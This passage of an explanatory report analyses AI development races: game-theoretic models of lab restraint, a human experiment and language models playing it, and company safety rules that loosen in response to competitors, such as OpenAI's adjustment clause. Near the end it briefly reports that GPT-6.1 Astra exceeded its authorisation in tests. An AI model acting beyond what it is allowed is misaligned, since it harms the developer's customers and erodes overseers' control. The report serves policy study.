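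The effect of a government limit on firms' resources also depends on how many firms there are. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, extra resources can also make the outcome safer, because the firms spend some of them on safety. A limit on computing power could then make the outcome less safe, and a regulator that looked only at speed would miss this.

### Publishing everything

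In Gan's model, labs would slow down to the coordinated pace without any rule if they all published their capability research immediately. They would then work from the same knowledge and finish on the same day, so none could get ahead by working faster. Each lab's research would also bring everyone's finish date forward and raise everyone's hazard in the same proportion. Each lab would weigh the same gain and loss as the industry as a whole, so the hurdle would fall to *r*.

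This argument for openness is unusual because it relies on making capability research less rewarding. It also requires labs to publish everything immediately. A lab that published four months late would keep a four-month head start, which multiplies its odds by about 1.35 at Gan's κ. A lab that kept some findings private would have a reason to speed up again, and foreign competitors outside the arrangement could use whatever the others published.

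Releasing a model's weights differs from publishing research because it shares a finished product but not necessarily the research behind it, usually after the lab has had some benefit from its lead. Open weights also help attackers, a danger outside the theoretical model, which covers only the risk of losing control of AI. Publishing all research seems a weaker practical remedy than a common limit on speed, because labs would have to prove they had published everything, and a secret finding is much easier to hide than a large training run.

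### How much depends on the assumptions

The 75 percent chance of catastrophe is an input. It comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and many people would put it lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. Gan recalculates the model for 25 percent:

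| | 75 percent at full speed | 25 percent at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hurdle for a racing lab, percent a month | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Hurdle under a common rule, percent a month | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Risk under a common rule | 6 percent | 4 percent |
| Contest's part of the gap, removed first | 91 percent | 69 percent |
| Contest's part of the gap, averaged over both orders | 65 percent | 44 percent |

The common rule is still much better than racing, but its advantage shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, and a lab acting alone could hope for only part of those 21 points. The externality now explains slightly more of the advantage than the contest does.

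If the danger at full speed is 10 percent, a month of delay at the racing speed reduces it by 0.63 percentage points. Labs acting separately would require a reduction of 0.75 points to accept that delay, even if the market did not reward speed, so they would race. They would still gain from a common rule, under which a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough. In the model, all the labs agree about the danger, so a worried developer whose rivals put it at 10 percent should expect them to respond less than the table of lone restraint suggests.

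The 8.3 percent hurdle also comes from an assumption rather than a measurement. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then chose the κ that makes this their best choice. If κ were half as large, they would put 8 percent into research and the risk would be 49 percent. If it were twice as large, they would put in 95 percent and the risk would be 81 percent. Nobody can currently estimate κ to within a factor of two, so the model is more useful for understanding why one developer's restraint achieves less than a common rule than for estimating the size of the difference.

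Each lab also chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole race, whereas the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can change speed at any time. A real lab could slow down for three months, see what its rivals did, and speed up again. It would then lose less by trying restraint than the table implies, but its rivals would have less reason to believe the restraint would last.

Finally, the common rule in the model is the best one for the labs but may not be best for the public. Gan leaves out the harm that a catastrophe would do to everybody else, which is a reason to go more slowly, and the benefit that customers would get from better models, which is a reason to go faster. The best speed for society could therefore be slower or faster than the labs' best speed.

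### What a single lab can promise

A lab that cannot rely on its rivals might still limit its own risk without falling too far behind. In the companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a lab can keep the monthly hazard under a ceiling while reaching every stage of development no more than 12 months late, since a rival would need about a year to catch up. The paper represents the rival only by this fixed 12-month limit, so the rival does not respond to anything.

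Whether the lab can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In Gan's example, the final model would have 57 times the permitted hazard if the lab had learned nothing about safety. The lab would have to halve the hazard 5.8 times to get it under the ceiling. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the lab spends all its computing power on safety, so getting under the ceiling takes at least 17 months. The lab has 30 months, which is the 18 months of a full-speed takeoff plus the 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the example assumes, 30 months is not enough and the lab has to break one of its promises.

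That calculation leaves no computing power for building the model, so Gan works out a schedule that does. The lab spends a year on nothing but safety, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so research that would have taken half of it a year earlier now takes an eighth, and the rest can go to safety. The schedule succeeds if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed, and at 69 percent the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. However, customers get no service for 30 months, which hardly any company could survive.

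If safety research is as productive as assumed, the lab can also keep both promises on a schedule with smaller losses. It spends 7.5 months on safety alone and then serves customers while it develops the model. Customers lose about half the value of the first two years' service, but only 4.1 percent of the value over five years. The chance of catastrophe is again 8 percent.

Neither figure includes the danger from rivals that keep racing. In Gan's model of the race, two labs at full speed create a combined 60 percent chance of catastrophe even if the third adds no risk. A lab can therefore keep its promise while the public remains in great danger.

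A lab that intends to pause should usually do so early. In the companion paper, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, with research computing power moved to safety, reduces the risk from 75 to 15 percent. By about month 17, a pause increases the risk, because the lab is already running a dangerous model and has little development left that new safety knowledge could make safer. Waiting until about month 9 is best only if stronger models make safety research much more productive and half of what the lab learned earlier would have gone out of date.

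If safety research achieves nothing, a lab that limits its research to 7.7 percent of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because it spends longer running dangerous models. A developer that plans to slow down alone should therefore first decide what safety work it will do with the extra time, and then consider whether others will follow.

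## Testing whether mutual restraint can hold without an enforcer

Two companies might each hold back because each expects that if it races, the other will too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study when two profit-seeking firms could sustain this restraint without an enforcer.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate *g*, slower than full speed. The frontier is the leading firm's capability.

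There is danger only when the frontier is above the threshold. A disaster can then end both firms' profits, and the hazard rises with the gap between the frontier and the threshold. A model above the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up, so a pause does not remove the danger at once. A firm can race, which means developing at full speed, or pace, which means holding capability back so that safety work can keep up. A firm at the threshold paces by moving at speed *g*.

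A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's, so both firms earn more when they advance together. Suppose they are level and exactly at the threshold. If both pace forever, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) and no disaster happens. If both race, their profits grow at α − β until a disaster ends them. Let *r* be the discount rate and λ the hazard above the threshold, constant for simplicity. For every unit of current profit, the future is then worth

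1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) if both pace, and 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) if both race.

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth the firms give up by pacing together. If the hazard rises with distance, the same condition applies to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the rising hazard does.

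The paper illustrates this with α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, which do not describe any real firm. With these values, the effective hazard has to be at least 0.5. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.400 and racing is worth 0.345.

### Three regions

A second cut-off, (1 − *g*)α, is the growth one firm gives up by pacing while its rival's speed stays the same. With these numbers, it equals 1.

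| Effective hazard | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | below 0.5 | only racing |
| Between the two cut-offs | 0.5 to 1 | racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | above 1 | only pacing |

In the lowest region, a firm that races from the threshold gets at least the racing payoff, whatever its rival does. If that payoff is higher than the payoff from pacing, the firm has no reason to keep to a paced arrangement.

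The middle region is an assurance game. Both firms prefer joint pacing, but each would race against a rival that always races. If neither firm is ahead, a firm that slows down alone does not improve safety, because its rival becomes the frontier developer.

Above the upper cut-off, a firm with a lead gains by pacing for a while even if its rival never slows down, because the danger it avoids outweighs the part of its lead it loses. Always racing is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

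Faster safety progress lowers both cut-offs. If *g* were 0.8, they would be 0.2 and 0.4, and a constant hazard of 0.9 would be in the pacing region. In Gan's model, more productive safety research led labs to race faster. Pacing firms also speed up here, from 0.5 to 0.8, but no faster than safety advances. This result assumes that safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, so neither has to pay for it.

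### The leader waits and the follower catches up

If one firm is ahead, the strategy that supports pacing requires the follower to race until it catches up. The leader decides whether to wait, and both firms pace once they are level.

Suppose the leader is at the threshold with a lead of 0.1. It moves at 0.5 while its rival moves at 1, so the rival draws level after 0.2 units of time. If both then pace, waiting is worth 0.370 to the leader, compared with 0.345 from racing immediately. If the rival keeps racing and the leader resumes racing too, waiting is worth 0.340. The leader risks losing about 0.005 to gain 0.025, so it should wait if it sees more than a 17 percent chance that its rival will pace once level. The simple assurance game near the start required a probability above two thirds. The leader needs much less trust here because it can resume racing if its rival does not pace.

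A large lead makes waiting less attractive because the leader has more to lose. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead prefers to race forever, even if it is certain that its rival would pace once it caught up. Firms that are level also keep racing if they are more than about 0.06 above the threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean losing too much growth and spending too long in danger. Voluntary pacing is therefore most likely between close rivals that begin before their models get far ahead of safety.

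The firms can also deter each other from racing with a threat. Each paces until either one stops, then races forever. The threat is credible if the hazard never exceeds the upper cut-off, because racing is then the best response to a rival that races. The paper proves that under this condition, firms starting level at the threshold can pace permanently if and only if they prefer joint pacing to joint racing. But the proof assumes that each firm sees exactly what the other is doing, and in practice one mistaken report of cheating could start a race that neither wanted.

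### Hidden capabilities

AI companies use models internally that outsiders know little about. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this with a delay, *L*, between building a capability and deploying it. Until the firm deploys the capability, rivals can't see it, and it brings in no profit and adds no danger.

A firm that secretly starts racing gains 1 − *g* on its rival in each unit of time. If the rival takes time *L* to notice, the cheat has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) by then, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.400, while cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once and nearly 0.417 if it takes very long to notice. The firms can sustain pacing if the delay is no longer than about 0.61, which allows a hidden lead of about 0.30.

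The paper's formula gives these limits for other constant hazards:

| Hazard | Longest delay at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | any |

Secrecy is most damaging when the firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing, because even a small hidden lead is then worth having. Both firms could therefore benefit from showing each other their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside each company. This version unrealistically assumes that an internal AI model creates no danger until the firm deploys it.

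*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studied a similar race two months earlier. In that model, a firm that stops cannot restart, and the danger comes from advancing the technology, so the danger ends when both firms stop. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain ceiling, because a firm that reaches it knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and prefer to stop too.

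The ceiling can still be dangerously high. In one example, the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises as the technology advances. If the firms always split the market equally, they stop at a technology level of about 1, where the hazard is 0.3. If the better product wins more of the market, they stop at about 3.5, where the hazard is 0.8.

When firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, the first to stop makes no progress while its rival keeps advancing, and the danger continues until the rival notices. If detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms keep racing until disaster, which is certain. With faster detection, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first.

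Fudenberg and Koh then consider a version where both firms would prefer to stop at once, but each doubts whether its rival would ever stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is moderate, the firms may stop immediately or race to disaster. If it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because it encourages each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first makes sense again only when detection becomes fast enough, so a partial improvement in transparency may not help.

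Leaders of AI companies say they would stop if others did. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answering "I think so" in January 2026 when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Aumann's objection to promises applies to these statements, because a company that intended to race would also want its rivals to pause.

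### People in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, tested how people behave in a simpler race. Participants played in pairs, each running an imaginary company. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6.

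A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player with more steps won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. A winner then lost everything with probability *p* if they had chosen Unsafe in every round, or half of *p* if they had chosen it in half the rounds. Tied players faced the same risk, but losers kept their points.

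If both players stick to one choice for nine rounds, each can expect the following:

| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player always Safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Player always Unsafe** | 121.6(1 − *p*) | 68(1 − *p*) |

Two Safe players get 59 points each: 50 from half the prize and 9 from the rounds. A Safe player with an Unsafe rival gets only 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. An Unsafe player with a Safe rival gets 100 + 9 × 2.4 = 121.6 if there is no setback, and two Unsafe players get 50 + 9 × 2 = 68 each.

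Safe is at least as good as Unsafe against a Safe rival when 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − *p*), or *p* ≥ about 0.515. It is at least as good against an Unsafe rival when 5.4 ≥ 68(1 − *p*), or *p* ≥ about 0.921. Unsafe is dominant below 0.515, and Safe is dominant above 0.921. Between these values, the game is an assurance game.

The researchers used maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 percent. At 10 percent, two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones (61.2 against 59), so there is little reason for restraint. The other two both produce assurance games, but players need very different amounts of trust. At 60 percent, a player should choose Safe only if the rival is more than 68 percent likely to do the same. At 90 percent, a 3 percent chance is enough.

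The players did not behave as though this difference mattered. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time at the lowest risk, and 56 percent of the time at both 60 and 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that people would choose Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60, but the data did not support this. People's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played either.

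Part of the explanation may be that players could change their choice during the race. A player who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds against a rival who always chooses Safe wins by half a step. Even at a maximum risk of 90 percent, that player has only a 10 percent chance of a setback and can expect about 99 points instead of 59. So when players can respond to each other, always choosing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 90 percent, the equilibrium strategy among the four the researchers compared is to start with Safe and then copy the rival. Companies may likewise be tempted to take a single shortcut that would let them win without adding much danger.

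Players tended to match their rivals. In a regression that included the main features of the race, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Some of this may reflect differences between pairs, since the effect was weaker, and just short of statistical significance, in an analysis that gave each pair its own general level of risk-taking.

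The evidence that falling behind leads to Unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed regression, players who were further behind chose Unsafe more often after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, but less often after rounds in which only they had chosen Unsafe. In the simpler regressions, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had not planned any of these analyses when they designed the experiment. A company that is behind may plausibly still cut corners, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

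### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reported what happened when language models played the race against copies of themselves. They compared the first five rounds with those of the human players:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33 percent |
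| GPT-5.4-nano | 54 percent |
| People | 56 percent |
| Three Gemini models | 73 to 83 percent |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe at nearly the same average rate as people, but its choices followed a different pattern. In an algorithm trained to predict the next choice, the rival's last move carried 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The figure for Claude Sonnet 5 was 51 percent, much closer to that for people, yet it chose Unsafe less than half as often as they did.

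The models also differed in how much the level of risk affected their choices. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at 10 percent risk and almost never at 90 percent, a much sharper change than people showed. Gemini 3 Flash went from 100 percent Unsafe at the lowest risk to 54 percent at the highest, while GPT-5-nano stayed between 12 and 15 percent at every risk level.

Individual people varied much more than repeated runs of one model. The researchers sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play and found all eleven among the human players, but only two among the runs of Claude Opus 5. Instructions also had a large effect. Telling a model to play the most risk-seeking character instead of the most cautious one raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

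The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only on another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. If a company used a language model to predict what its rivals would do, the answer could therefore depend mostly on the model and the wording of the question. Even a model that predicted their average behavior correctly would probably understate how much real rivals differ.

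### Deploying first to avoid coming second

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic about restraint than Fudenberg and Koh. In Tan's model, two developers decide when to deploy a very powerful AI. The first to deploy spends *I*. With probability π the AI is safe and the first developer gains *V*. Otherwise both developers suffer a loss *D*. If the second gets no share of the prize, their expected payoffs are

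first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

second: −(1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a developer compares them. Going first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, however bad the disaster would be.

For example, let π be 0.8, *I* 10 and *D* 100. Going first is better than coming second if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but the first developer expects to gain from deployment only if the prize is worth more than 37.5. With a prize of 30, the first developer expects to lose 6 and the second expects to lose 20, so each would rather deploy at an expected loss than let the other go first. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region". Doubling *D* raises the upper limit to 62.5 and leaves the lower limit unchanged.

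Tan concludes that a greater danger does not deter the race. But a developer that waits suffers the second payoff only if its rival goes ahead. Suppose the probability of that is *q*, and nobody gains or loses anything if neither deploys. Going first is then worthwhile only if

π*V* − *I* > (1 − *q*)(1 − π)*D*.

The loss *D* disappears from this condition only when the rival is certain to deploy (*q* = 1). With a prize of 30 and a *D* of 100, the developer should deploy if *q* is above 30 percent. With a *D* of 200, *q* has to be above 65 percent. A greater danger therefore favors waiting if there is a reasonable chance that the rival will wait too.

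Tan contrasts his model with that of Abraham and colleagues, in which developers choose whether to race and mutual restraint can be stable. Tan's model assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep accelerating. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back models in autumn 2026, which does not fully support that assumption. But those were temporary delays by two companies, and a developer may have other rivals that would not wait.

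In Tan's model, worry about AI can also make a developer hurry. Suppose a developer thinks it has an 80 percent chance of deploying safely and its rival has only a 70 percent chance. Going first then seems to reduce the expected loss from disaster by 0.1 × 100 = 10, which offsets the whole investment, so the developer would go first for any prize, however small. If its rival also believes itself to be the safer of the two, both will rush.

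Sharing the prize would weaken the incentive to rush. In the example, if the second developer were guaranteed 40 percent of the prize, neither would deploy until the prize reached 62.5, the point where deployment starts to benefit the two together. A large enough penalty on the first developer alone would have the same effect, because it would not cancel out. Tan expects verification to calm the early part of a race but not the end, when a developer that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system.

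### Who bears the risk

In the experiment, an Unsafe player risked only its own winnings, whereas in the other models a disaster hurts everyone. Changing the experiment's payoffs shows how much this difference matters.

Suppose a setback wiped out both players' earnings, and two Unsafe players were no more likely to cause one than a single Unsafe player. A Safe player with an Unsafe rival would then expect 5.4(1 − *p*) instead of 5.4. Choosing Unsafe against the same rival would still be worth 68(1 − *p*). The factor (1 − *p*) cancels, as in Tan's model, so Unsafe would be worth more at every risk below certainty. The upper cut-off of 0.921 would disappear, and no risk would make it worthwhile to choose Safe alone. The lower cut-off of 0.515 would not change, so two players who trusted each other could still both choose Safe.

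Suppose that each Unsafe player adds a separate risk of wiping out both. Two Unsafe players would then each expect 68(1 − *p*)², and the 0.921 cut-off would apply again. A developer would have a selfish reason for restraint even though everyone shares the harm, because its own restraint removes some of the danger. The table shows the two ways in which the models differ.

| Model | Who suffers the harm | Can one developer reduce it while its rival races? |
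|---|---|---|
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | both firms | only while it is ahead |
| *Racing to Ruin* | both firms | no, if they are level |
| The race experiment | a winner who chose Unsafe | yes, its own risk |
| Tan | both developers | no, if the rival is certain to deploy |
| Gan | every lab | yes, the part it causes |

In all five, racing can continue even when the racers would be better off holding back together. Greater danger encourages restraint in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models but does not change the decision to deploy first in Tan's. In the experiment, people who bore the risk alone chose Unsafe just as often when it was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. The experiment did not test whether people would be more or less careful if they shared the harm with a rival.

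Real faults in AI models differ in the same way. A model that exceeds its authorisation, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in tests, will often harm its developer's own customers first, so the developer has a reason to fix it whatever rivals do. One developer's restraint prevents much less harm when the danger is that attackers will misuse a capability a rival is about to release anyway. Voluntary restraint is therefore likely to be more dependable when a fault harms the developer's own customers, and a developer worried about misuse has a greater need for evidence that its rivals will hold back too.

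## Writing a company rule that depends on competitors

A company can wait until a rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards to decide how to respond, or it can write its response into its deployment rule in advance. The requirements of a competitor-contingent rule depend on what other developers do or have achieved.

### Four forms of rule

A fixed rule requires the same safeguards whatever rivals do. A loosening rule lets the company weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. A tightening rule sets minimum safeguards and requires the company to exceed them when a rival does. A threshold rule takes effect only when enough other developers have accepted it.

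Suppose two companies play the earlier prisoner's dilemma over many rounds. Each gets 6 in a round when both are careful and 5 when both cut corners. If only one is careful, it gets 3 and its rival gets 7.

| Rule | Response when the rival cuts corners | Payoffs to company and rival |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | stays careful | 3 and 7 |
| Loosening | stays careful until it notices, then cuts corners | 3 and 7, then 5 and 5 |
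| Tightening | keeps to its minimum | 3 and 7 if the minimum is careful, 5 and 5 if not |
| Threshold | never starts being careful | 5 and 5 |

A rival that cuts corners gains 1 in every round if the company's rule is fixed. If the rule loosens in response, the rival gains 1 a round until the company reacts and loses 1 a round after that. If the company takes three rounds to react, the rival's total losses exceed its gains from the seventh round onwards. This is the best argument for a loosening rule, because the prospect of losing its advantage may keep the rival careful. But the rival has to know about the rule and expect the race to last that long. If it cuts corners anyway, the public ends up with two careless developers instead of one.

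A tightening rule does nothing about a careless rival, but it makes going first easier. Suppose both companies are cutting corners and one becomes careful, losing 2 in the first round. If the other company's rule makes it follow a round later, the first company gains 1 in every later round and is ahead from the fourth. OpenAI has a weak version of such a rule. In the framework it wrote for Californian and European law, OpenAI promises a yearly assessment that considers new industry best practices, but does not promise to adopt them.

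A company whose rule takes effect only once enough developers join loses nothing to defectors, but the rule protects nobody until then. If all five developers in a market have to join, any one of them can block the rule, but if three are enough, the other two can benefit without accepting the limits.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

The best-known loosening rule is a clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In each area, a model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, and a model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

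The clause applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical model without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but does not have to. The definitions of High and Critical stay the same, so a rival's release cannot make OpenAI's model count as less dangerous.

OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the four conditions. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, makes a recommendation, which senior management can accept or reject. A board committee oversees these decisions. The advisory group may consult outside experts, and employees can report suspected violations internally.

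OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival has acted as described, but the framework does not define what evidence is enough. OpenAI can test what a rival's model refuses to do, but it can see little of the rival's monitoring and security. A rival's silence about these protections does not rigorously confirm that it lacks them. Confirmation is harder still for a model that a rival has developed but not released, though OpenAI mentioned only releases when it announced the clause.

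OpenAI must also judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". This is a test of marginal risk, with no numerical threshold for "meaningfully". Weakening the safeguards on a Critical model because a rival had released an unprotected High one would be a clear failure. The wording of the trigger would permit this because it does not require the two models to be equally capable. The decision therefore depends on OpenAI's estimate of the added risk, which outsiders would need to see in order to dispute it.

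Public acknowledgement is the easiest condition to check, because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has made a statement. OpenAI would fail it by weakening safeguards without saying so. However, outsiders would have to notice the change to object, and the clause sets no deadline for acknowledging it. By contrast, OpenAI promises to publish an explanation of material changes to its legal framework within 30 days.

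Finally, OpenAI has to keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information that supports this claim. It would plainly fail this condition if its protections were weaker in every respect. But OpenAI lists several ways to stop malicious users, including training the model to refuse, monitoring how people use it and limiting access to trusted customers. If one company's model refuses more and the other company monitors more, each can call itself more protective. If the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard would satisfy the condition.

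OpenAI could also bypass the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models and any public evidence of those companies' safeguards. A rival's careless release could therefore help OpenAI's existing safeguards pass an ordinary review. Because OpenAI would not be adjusting its requirements, it would not have to announce anything or show that it was still more protective than the rival.

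### Whether OpenAI has used it

The clause still seems to be in force, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced using it. OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) described this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. But in September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version, and the company was still applying the High and Critical levels when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

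OpenAI arguably had a reason to use the clause during those months, because Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, whose safeguards were easy to defeat. OpenAI strengthened its own safeguards instead. It paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and introduced monitoring that uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's November statement that it had applied its "strongest safeguards yet".

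OpenAI was responding to its own incident and its own model's abilities. It had rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, probably well above GLM-5.3, so weaker safeguards would have been hard to reconcile with the condition on overall risk. A better test of the clause will come when a rival releases an unprotected model about as capable as OpenAI's best.

OpenAI's legal framework may limit how far the company could loosen its safeguards. It has no competitor clause, and it forbids OpenAI to release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. It also covers smaller disasters, starting at a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable under both frameworks, but it has a legal duty to follow what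 it has published under the legal one.

### The rules at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* takes rivals into account without a special clause. When the company decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If similar models have few protections, the framework treats the risk added by Google's release as probably low. It does not require Google to announce that it has relied on this reasoning or to remain more protective than the rival.

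A related provision recommends a level of security for model weights for each danger, but lets Google accept a lower level if it matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review on a blog by members of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the higher security level that Google now recommends for dangers of misuse. That improvement is less firm than it looks if Google can match a badly protected rival instead. The review also criticises the framework for not explaining who can block a deployment.

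Google considers what rivals have released for some dangers, but its list of considerations for deployment safeguards leaves this out for models that could speed up AI research or escape human control. This makes sense, because a Google model that escaped control would add to the danger regardless of what rivals had released. OpenAI's clause covers all three of its areas, including AI that improves itself, so only its condition on overall risk separates dangers of this kind from the others.

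The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had recently published fuller versions of their frameworks, but that these "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to decide. Unclear authority is a particular problem for a rule that depends on competitors, because someone has to decide whether a rival's conduct justifies a change.

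OpenAI also credits Meta's framework as a partial source for the criteria it uses to choose which risks to track. One criterion is that a harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it with existing tools. Competitors could weaken a rule that uses this definition, because each careless release adds to the existing tools. OpenAI guards against this by comparing with tools that do not include frontier AI, such as those available in 2021.

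A company can also avoid a rule that does not depend on competitors. xAI set a fixed limit on how often a model may lie, but avoided it by deciding that the limit did not cover a coding model.

### How two clauses can loosen each other

Suppose companies A and B each block 90 percent of dangerous requests. Each has a clause that lets it loosen its safeguards if the other's are weaker, as long as it still blocks at least 2 percentage points more than the other. Each also underestimates the other's blocking rate by 10 points.

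A believes that B blocks only 80 percent, so A drops to 82. B then believes that A blocks 72 percent, so B drops to 74. The table continues the sequence and shows what would happen if both companies also had a fixed floor of 70 percent.

| Move | Company | What it thinks the other blocks, without a floor | Its new level without a floor | Its new level with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 80 percent | 82 percent | 82 percent |
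| 2 | B | 72 percent | 74 percent | 74 percent |
| 3 | A | 64 percent | 66 percent | 70 percent |
| 4 | B | 56 percent | 58 percent | 70 percent |

After four moves without a floor, A lets through 34 percent of dangerous requests and B lets through 42 percent, up from 10 percent at the start. Each move left the company making it 8 points less protective than its rival, because it overestimated the share of dangerous requests the rival let through by 10 points and aimed to stay only 2 points below that estimate. Each company could still honestly say at every step that it was staying more protective than its rival.

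If the companies estimated each other correctly, neither would loosen its safeguards. A margin of 12 points would also keep them from loosening, because A would then have to block at least 92 percent and blocks only 90. A "stay more protective" condition can therefore stop mutual loosening, but only if the margin is larger than the likely error. OpenAI's clause does not specify a margin. It does require sharing supporting information, which helps because the rival can correct a mistaken claim about its own safeguards, although the rival may have to reveal some of them to do so.

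Even with perfect information, if a third company blocked only 20 percent, A and B could both drop to 22 percent and still be more protective than that company. The condition on overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but it may fail if each company examines only its latest change, since a small reduction can look harmless beside the danger the others have already created. A stricter version would compare the total of all reductions with the original safeguards.

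The floor works in both cases because it stops A and B at 70 percent, whatever they believe about each other and whatever the third company does. But a company at the floor is back under a fixed rule and suffers the same losses to a careless rival. It will be tempted to lower the floor, and a company can usually rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did in 2026.

Weaker safeguards can also remain after the reason for them is gone. If B went back to 90 percent, a clause like OpenAI's would not require A to follow. A could add that requirement, or it could let each adjustment expire after a few months unless it confirmed again that B was still careless. An expiry date seems better because A would need new evidence to keep its weaker safeguards.

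### The argument over loosening

OpenAI's clause drew immediate criticism, including from Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute (Fortune, 2025). The main objection to clauses of this kind is that they start a race to the bottom, in which the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI evidently expected this objection, because it says it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid such a race. The example of A and B suggests that the critics are right to worry and that OpenAI's remedy is incomplete.

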